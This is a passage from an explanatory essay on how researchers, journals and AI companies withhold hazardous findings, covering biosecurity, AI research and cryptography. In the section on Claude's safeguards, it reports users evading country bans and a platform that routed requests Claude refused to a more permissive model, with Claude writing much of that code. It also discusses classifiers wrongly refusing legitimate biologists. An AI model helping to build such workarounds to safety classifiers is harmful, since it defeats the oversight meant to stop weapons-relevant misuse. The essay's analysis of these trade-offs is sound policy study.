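The second form includes two sets of scores, one for likelihood and one for impact. For likelihood, 1 means almost no chance or very unlikely and 5 means very likely or almost certain, a scale adapted from the one US intelligence agencies use. For impact, 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic. The team averages each set, makes an adjustment, and places the project on a five-by-five grid. The grid has four risk groups, each with its own recommendation.

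| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no special limits |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose a team wants to find out which dangerous microbes the air sensors at large airports would miss. On the first form, the lead researcher writes that a list of the sensors' blind spots might help an attacker but would also let officials fix them. Managers approve the project on condition that the team stores the list separately. Six weeks in, the team scores the four likelihood questions 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3. It scores the impact questions 1, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2. If the adjustment leaves these averages unchanged, the project falls in the intermediate group, and the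 team can plan a paper that omits the list.

In the last month, a junior analyst finds a single fault that affects almost every sensor. The team fills in the forms again, and the new scores put the project in the high-risk group. Only the sensor makers and a few officials see the full report. Travellers are safer if the makers fix the fault, but the analyst has nothing to show a future employer.

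In its forms, RAND asks what the public would lose if the team withheld the information, including benefits unrelated to security. But the forms leave out the researcher's lost credit, the risk of a rival publishing first, and the effect on the researcher's career. Some of RAND's researchers may need publications less than university scientists do, since they can also build a reputation with the officials who read their reports. A university that copied the framework would have to address the losses to researchers itself.

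In difficult cases, managers can convene a board of experts from inside and outside the organisation. Atanda and colleagues call this board an independent review entity, but the managers choose when to consult it and can overrule it. This arrangement gives managers expert advice quickly, but the board has far less independence than Evans, Selgelid and Simpson wanted for bodies that restrict research.

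The grid is also crude for rare disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance get the same score. If the disaster would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases, although the bird flu estimates suggest that experts' figures might differ by more than this factor of 100.

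The first stage depends on the researcher noticing the hazard. Before the Swiss invitation, the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would presumably have written that their work posed no hazard. The later stages, which every approved project has to go through, give such a team two more chances to notice one. RAND tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects, but Atanda and colleagues do not report testing whether different reviewers would reach the same decision about the same project.

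### Secrecy by habit

Many decisions about hazardous information involve no form or board, because a researcher decides not to mention something to a colleague. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, eleven experienced biosecurity specialists describe how they make these decisions.

When starting out, one specialist found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem the field was trying to solve, because colleagues would not describe it. Another said that other people's secrecy caused more trouble than the sensitive information itself, because it is difficult to decide what to work on without knowing the threat. This second specialist thought that junior staff suffered most, and that a few people had gained great influence from knowing things others did not. Where the specialist could check those people's reasoning on other subjects,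 the specialist found too many mistakes to justify that much trust.

A newcomer who cannot check a claim has to defer to whoever made it. This may lead junior researchers to settle on the few projects their seniors have already approved, and two groups that do not discuss their work may unknowingly duplicate it. Mistakes can also last longer because people will not discuss their evidence and so cannot pool it.

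Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders to pay for protection. Suppose an adviser wants a government to buy respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, at $500 each, for a total of $40 billion. A finance minister would reasonably ask what kind of outbreak could justify spending that much and why cheaper masks would not do. If the adviser refuses to answer because the answer is an information hazard, the minister has little reason to agree.

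Even the label "dual use" can discourage discussion. According to *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026), people sometimes use it as a moral accusation, which creates a culture of silence, or to justify broad restrictions that protect institutions more than researchers or the public. A young scientist who expects to be called reckless may not ask for advice.

Other specialists thought the caution was justified. One worried that public discussion of biological threats could inspire more people to try to cause them, and preferred to tell only those who needed to know. Another was irritated by colleagues who respond to a frightening paper by writing another that explains exactly how to misuse it. Atanda and colleagues give the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The programme never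 led to an attack, which also suggests that reading papers is not enough to carry one out.

The specialists disagreed about what inspires attackers. One thought that exotic stories about killing a billion people from a garage were more dangerous than an honest account of the years of work, high costs and good chance of getting caught. If so, experts who stay silent leave those stories unchallenged. Nobody has measured either effect. 80,000 Hours also chose specialists it considered trustworthy, not a representative sample.

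Several specialists preferred to adjust the detail to the audience. Security officials might need specifics, other biosecurity researchers a general description, and the public only the reasons for acting. One specialist who worked in government could pass a warning directly to people able to act on it, but thought academics often had no safe way to do so. A regular channel for such warnings would cost money, but it would spare junior scientists from choosing between publishing a danger and keeping quiet about it.

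### Managed access to DNA-screening data

A managed-access channel now exists for at least one set of results. Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous, though most do so voluntarily. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and other organisations reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that orders for their genes passed these checks. They had already warned the makers of the screening software, who improved it before the paper came out. This was a version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, except that the improved software still missed about 3% of the designs that seemed most likely to work, so the full data could still help someone evade it.

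Other scientists need those data to test the screening software and improve it further. The researchers therefore gave the hazardous data and code to a custodian, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants must give their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each request is legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they can use the material and whom they can show it to.

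The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to pass it to another custodian if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded the arrangement with an endowment.

The plan for the bird flu papers failed in 2012 partly because nobody was both able and willing to do this job. The screening team had an easier task because its results came from computers, no government had tried to restrict them, and the authors, the journal and the custodian agreed on the terms before publication. The authors kept the credit for the discovery, as the botulinum authors had in 2013, but this time other scientists could apply for the missing details.

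The remaining burden falls mainly on applicants and on whoever funds the custodian. Suppose that each request costs $2,000 to review and that 50 arrive each year. The reviews would cost $100,000 annually, and at a 4% return an endowment would need to be

$100,000 ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 million.

A large software company can afford to pay a custodian to manage access to a single paper's restricted material, but a university laboratory can't, so most authors would need a shared custodian with its own funding. Applicants from well-known institutions will also find it easier to prove good intentions than those from small laboratories in countries the access committee knows little about.

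Access can be too narrow even for people who work on the defences. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained that the government shares only some of the sequences it considers dangerous with the people who check DNA orders. They might therefore approve an order the government knows is harmful. The specialist called this probably the best argument against the way the field treats information hazards.

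### Genome models with missing data

Developers of AI models for biology can also leave hazardous data out of training, which limits a model before anyone uses it. A genome model learns patterns from DNA sequences and can then propose new sequences. In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported in *Science* that it had used such a model to create viruses that do not exist in nature. *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (Weber, 2026) puts the number of viruses at 16, and *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac) identifies the model as Evo 2.

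The new viruses all infect the bacterium *E. coli* and are harmless to people. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that they are more than 90% similar to known viruses and that the model's training data excluded viruses that infect plants or animals. The exclusion evidently did not prevent useful work, since such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. But it probably makes the model less helpful to scientists who study animal viruses, including those who design vaccines.

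It is less clear how much protection the exclusion provides. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 strain, or whether data on viruses in general would be enough. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that models could still make predictions about sensitive molecules left out of their training data. Adding deliberate errors to the data on those molecules worked better, because it made the predictions less accurate. Genome models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test a model instead of assuming that excluding data has removed a capability.

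Evo 2 is also open, so anyone can download it and train it further, and other researchers have already adapted it for new tasks. Someone with the missing data could try to train the model on them. The developers cannot monitor for this or withdraw the model, whereas a company that offers its model only through a website can do both.

The team posted the virus paper online in September 2025, almost eleven months before *Science* published it, so a journal could have done little about it by 2026. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks scientists should not extend the work to viruses of more complex organisms without safeguards. Researchers currently choose most of these safeguards themselves.

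Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed grading access to the data that train these models. The strictest limits would cover data that could teach a model how viruses become more transmissible, more harmful, or more resistant to immunity and treatment. Pappas compares this to biosafety levels, which restrict work on viruses such as Ebola to certain laboratories. As with the screening data, someone would have to store the restricted data and judge requests, and the laboratories that produced them would probably lose some of the citations that open data bring. Limits would work best on new data, because nobody can recall the virus genomes already public.

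The case for acting early is that these models replace some experiments. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), they can increasingly predict which species a virus can infect, something scientists used to learn by testing animals. A scientist who is barred from doing an experiment with federal money might still be able to predict its result on a computer.

Developers could also test finished models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) recommends checking for risks of large-scale harm, such as pandemics, before release. But researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Testing takes time, so a developer that does it could fall behind rivals that skip it.

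### Biologists and Claude's safeguards

General-purpose AI models can help biologists at many stages of a project, from reading the literature to writing a grant application. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, uses classifiers, programs that check exchanges and block those that look dangerous. It added new protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those protections narrowly targeted certain tasks related to such weapons. Later models could help with complex research, and the company now restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions on some of them, most notably Claude Fable 5.

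Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that might support biological weapons.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | The classifier blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The researcher could use only two weaker models, which gave limited help |
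| Finding genes that help poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules from animal venoms, partly for painkillers | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

The users had all bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, and Anthropic closed the accounts it found. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The poxvirus project, for example, aimed to weaken the virus by removing a gene. Knowing which gene matters could help someone make a safer virus or a more dangerous one, and a grant application for either purpose would look much the same.

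Anthropic had deliberately left the venom and toxin work outside the scope of the classifier, which was meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. A classifier strict enough to stop these projects would also stop much research on painkillers. The company concludes that a classifier cannot both prevent the harm and allow the benefit, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

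Anthropic gives no figure for how often its safeguards refuse legitimate biologists. It did examine 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This suggests that most of the work was harmless even in a group chosen because of security concerns, though it does not measure refusals.

Wrongful refusals are hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that biologists send 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If a trusted-user programme exempted the senders of 80% of the harmless requests, wrongful refusals would fall to about 200, but a dangerous user who got into the programme would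 also avoid the classifier.

Trusted-user programmes shift the burden on users from being refused to having to apply. Anthropic wants evidence about a user's account and institution, and wants to keep records of what users do so that it can detect misuse. Showing an affiliation is easy for a scientist at a large university but may be harder for a student, an independent researcher or a new company. Someone in a country that Anthropic does not serve cannot apply at all. Some scientists also worry that a leak of the stored records could give their unpublished ideas to a rival.

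Outsiders have few ways to check Anthropic's account. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and some of the agents and techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. It also has a commercial interest in the trusted-user programmes it recommends. However, it loses business when it refuses requests, and it published evidence of gaps in its own safeguards, which makes the account more credible.

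A refused request may still get an answer elsewhere. The chikungunya application came through an online platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developers set up the platform to send sensitive requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, and Claude wrote much of the code.

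## AI companies withhold models and findings, 2023–2026

A company may benefit from withholding a result because secrecy also keeps it from competitors, whereas a university laboratory usually loses by withholding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a new training method would bring an AI company 5 units in reputation and easier hiring but would let rivals copy the method and take 30 units of business. The company is 25 units better off keeping the method secret, even if nobody could ever misuse it. If outside researchers would have gained 40 units from reading about the method, they lose that benefit.

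A company worried only about its rivals would also keep a method secret, so its silence is weak evidence that the method is dangerous. When a company could sell what it withholds, however, it has a financial incentive to release it. If customers would pay 50 units to use a new model, withholding it means giving up that income, so the decision is better evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

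### Missing methods at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 while holding back the full model. In March 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

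Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was at the time a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. Most of the company had worked on the model for a long time, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to matter more later, because it would eventually become easy to do great harm with such models. OpenAI also planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

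OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 probably did the company little harm, since customers could use the model without knowing how it worked. It did more harm to outside researchers, who could not check for themselves whether the training data included test questions, or trace a bias in the model to the data that caused it.

Google had more reason than most companies to regret openness, because its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results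 that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

A person close to the company told the newspaper that the changes helped researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on papers that the company would later block for strategic or competitive reasons. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block papers about security flaws. None of the reasons given concerns misuse, so the six-month hold looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. It may still slow the spread of a dangerous method, but only if that method is also commercially valuable.

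The company's researchers bore some of the burden. One former employee said that being unable to publish kills a researcher's career. High salaries may partly compensate them, much as Szilard proposed compensating physicists in 1940.

### METR's redacted assessment

Withholding evidence about how fast AI is improving harms more people than withholding a training method, because a training method mainly helps people who build AI, while the evidence also helps everyone else decide how to govern it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

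Anthropic let the evaluators interview staff and gave them data on training runs and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase.

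METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full version in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a reply of 4 December, saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for companies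 to slow down.

This reasoning combines two motives that usually conflict, protecting the public and protecting a competitive lead. If faster AI development is dangerous, a finding that speeds up rivals harms the public as well as Anthropic. Scher (2026) argues similarly in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that keeping methods secret would slow anyone trying to build advanced AI covertly, though such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. But the same secrecy preserves Anthropic's lead while its own research continues to accelerate, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

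The committee's request is a better test of Anthropic's argument, because members of parliament do not build AI models. Byrne (2026) answered White the same day and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that some material should not be published, but thought the company's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. A leak from the committee could still help a rival. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how other industries reduce that risk with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Unless Anthropic can explain why such measures would not work here, its argument justifies the public redactions better than refusing the committee.

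An earlier difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts is harder to justify. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The company did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But disclosing the uncertainty would have told readers how close the company was to two without giving rivals a method to copy. The uncertainty also mattered for a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of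 mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The contract between evaluator and company affects what outsiders can learn. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under those terms in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reported no redactions, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report. In November METR saw far more and published less of it. But it had won the right to tell readers when Anthropic had cut something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

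The access was still unusually generous. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically get access for days rather than weeks, and that two organisations had less than a week to test an earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and urged Congress to subpoena the rest. If companies expected every private disclosure to become public, they might stop giving evaluators access.

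### Tiered release

Companies can also offer different versions of a finished model to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model on 9 November. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

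This is managed access applied to a product. The company loses some sales and has to check applicants, but it loses much less than if it withheld the model entirely, because most customers can buy Fable. It can also use its most capable models in its own research before it sells them, whereas a virologist who abandons a dangerous experiment gets no such private benefit. In the discussion Mowshowitz collects, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones and can run them on far more computing power.

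Outside researchers may find it harder to learn what a restricted model can do. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards on a public version can hide the model's abilities, so a test might measure the safeguards instead. An approved laboratory can avoid this problem, but a critic without approval has to rely on the company or the laboratory.

Small defenders are in a similar position. Attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, such as where a program's weak points are, and a safeguard cannot always distinguish between them. A security company can apply for the less restricted version, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the only technician at a small hospital, may lack a qualifying organisation or the time to apply. They still benefit if an approved company finds and fixes a flaw in shared software. Nobody is likely to do the same for a program that only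 the hospital uses, and criminals may be able to search that program for flaws with another company's more permissive model.

### Three security disclosures

When a model finds a flaw, someone has to decide how to disclose it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

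The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a key that takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break reduces the work to about 2⁶⁴ steps, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no users, and it warned the officials who were choosing a standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They lost years of work because of the discovery itself rather than any choice about disclosure. Publication also benefited Anthropic by advertising its model.

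The flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, needed the more careful approach of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. But word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were released. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to turn the rumour into a working attack before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

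By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The rapid response may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. In either case, website operators and their readers bore the consequences of the leak. The episode also suggests that a 90-day deadline is riskier than it used to be, since a hint about a flaw is more useful to someone whose AI model can search for it.

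In March 2026, Google published an estimate of the size of quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography, but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would run. This cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies, and nobody could fix the weakness within 90 days, a common deadline for disclosing software flaws. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, its basic units, could break the cryptography in minutes. Nobody has built a computer that large, but the estimate was nearly 20 times lower than earlier ones.

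They argued that defenders need to know how close the danger is but do not need the attack itself. Replacing the cryptography will take years, they said, and nobody can move coins whose owners have lost their keys, which may include a large part of the 2.3 million dormant bitcoins at risk. They also argued that a claim without evidence would have been harmful, because unfounded fear can damage a currency that depends on public confidence. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invited others to discuss common rules for such disclosures.

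| | HAWK | PHP | Elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time | No | On an estimated 70% of websites | Very widely |
| Remedy | Drop the scheme | Install a fix | Replace the cryptography over years |
| What came out | The attack | A leak, then emergency fixes | A cost estimate, with proof |
| Who bore the cost | The designers | Website operators and readers | Researchers who wanted the circuits |

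### Proof without disclosure

Babbush and colleagues published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Suppose someone claims to know the combination of a safe. A doubter writes a random word on a slip of paper, pushes it through a slot in the safe and turns away. If the other person then reads out the word, they almost certainly opened the safe, and the doubter has learned nothing about the combination.

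Google's proof worked roughly as follows:

1. The team wrote a program that counts the operations in a circuit and tests whether it gives the right answers for a set of sample inputs.
2. A scrambling function applied to the circuit itself chose the inputs, so the team could not simply pick easy ones.
3. The team ran the program on its secret circuit and produced a short certificate that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed.
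4. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

Testing a sample is enough because a bad circuit would almost certainly fail. If a circuit gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 1,000 random tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. More tests reduce that chance further, which matters because someone cheating could keep altering the circuit in the hope of drawing test inputs it handles correctly.

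The certificate also secures priority. In 2013 the car immobiliser researchers posted a hash of their paper, which could prove after publication that the paper had existed earlier, but not that it was correct. Google's proof did both at once, so the team could claim the discovery without first revealing it.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had a better circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

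Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that about two months after Google withheld its circuits, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits that needed similar resources and slightly fewer operations. Gidney, one of the Google paper's lead authors, had expected this. Four months before the proof, his team had published, for an unrelated purpose, a better way to multiply on a quantum computer, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive step in the attack. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and worked out the connection.

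Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. Announcing a secret solution attracted many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can be most of what a capable researcher needs. Bostrom described these risks as attention hazard and idea hazard. Gidney adds that if a suitable quantum computer existed, criminals could also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details.

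Two months of secrecy barely helped defenders, because they need years to replace the cryptography and attackers had no machine that could run the circuits. The method might be more useful for a result whose components have not already been published. It probably could not have replaced METR's missing evidence. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and a program that can certify that a circuit passes a test cannot certify that an evaluator's judgement is sound.

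### Two proposals for reviewing AI research

In all these cases the discoverer or the company decided what to withhold. Scher, who works at MIRI, considered 28 ways governments could check compliance with a possible treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. One is government pre-publication review, in which companies and researchers doing work close to the prohibited kind would submit their results to inspectors, who would check them, perhaps with automated classifiers. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, and warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research.

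Review would catch accidental violations better than deliberate ones, because someone deliberately breaking the treaty would not submit a paper. Inspectors might also miss the work, because it can require too little computing power to detect reliably. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models.

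Governments would pay the inspectors under this scheme, which could be expensive. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography covered a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. Scher suggests that tens of thousands of people might be relevant to advanced AI. If 20,000 of them each submitted two papers a year, inspectors would have 40,000 to read, which explains the interest in automation. Authors would face delays and, if inspectors blocked a paper, lose credit for their work. Scher does not propose to compensate them. Judging by the wartime patent orders, small companies with nothing else to sell would suffer most.

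Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would leave the decision with researchers but make them answer for it. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert. Before withholding anything, its members would sign a form covering:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
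- whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it
- how much to release
- when to reconsider

A public log would then record the decision, the date for reconsidering it, the kind of material withheld and the members' names. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of those hearing the appeal would be new to the case. Navaie wants to prevent researchers from using danger as an excuse for selective secrecy. METR's table of missing evidence already resembles such a log, but in its explanation to readers and its letter to parliament, Anthropic did not name who had approved the cuts or give a date for reviewing them.

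The institution doing the research would pay for the committee. If three people each spent ten hours on a case at $150 an hour, it would cost $4,500, which is trivial for Google but not for a doctoral student. The members would also risk their reputations, so they might charge more or refuse to serve. Independent reviewers already seem scarce. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found no independent check of any paper's main claim. Authors would still lose most of the credit for withheld work, though a dated entry in the log would show that it existed. A company that adopted the system alone would bear costs that its rivals avoided, which Navaie treats as a coordination problem.

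### The antitrust suit

Companies could solve that problem by agreeing to wait together, as biologists did in 1974. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's collective action argument also supports cooperation. But AI companies, unlike university biologists, sell competing products, so such an agreement may violate US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint delay can leave customers with fewer or worse products, as a cartel does.

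On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

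The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives can hold the same opinion independently. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and a company's lawyers may respond by keeping its staff out of safety talks.

An agreement among AI companies to delay a model could violate antitrust law even if its motive were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Sharing the cost of a delay could look even more suspicious. If three companies paid a fourth to postpone a model, a court might see them as paying a rival not to compete. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law can apply when a drug maker pays another company to delay a cheaper copy of its medicine.

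Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies that they may share a test for dangerous behaviour or report a security flaw to one another. Guidance would give much less protection to a pact to delay products, and it would not bind a court. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would make a pact unnecessary, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.
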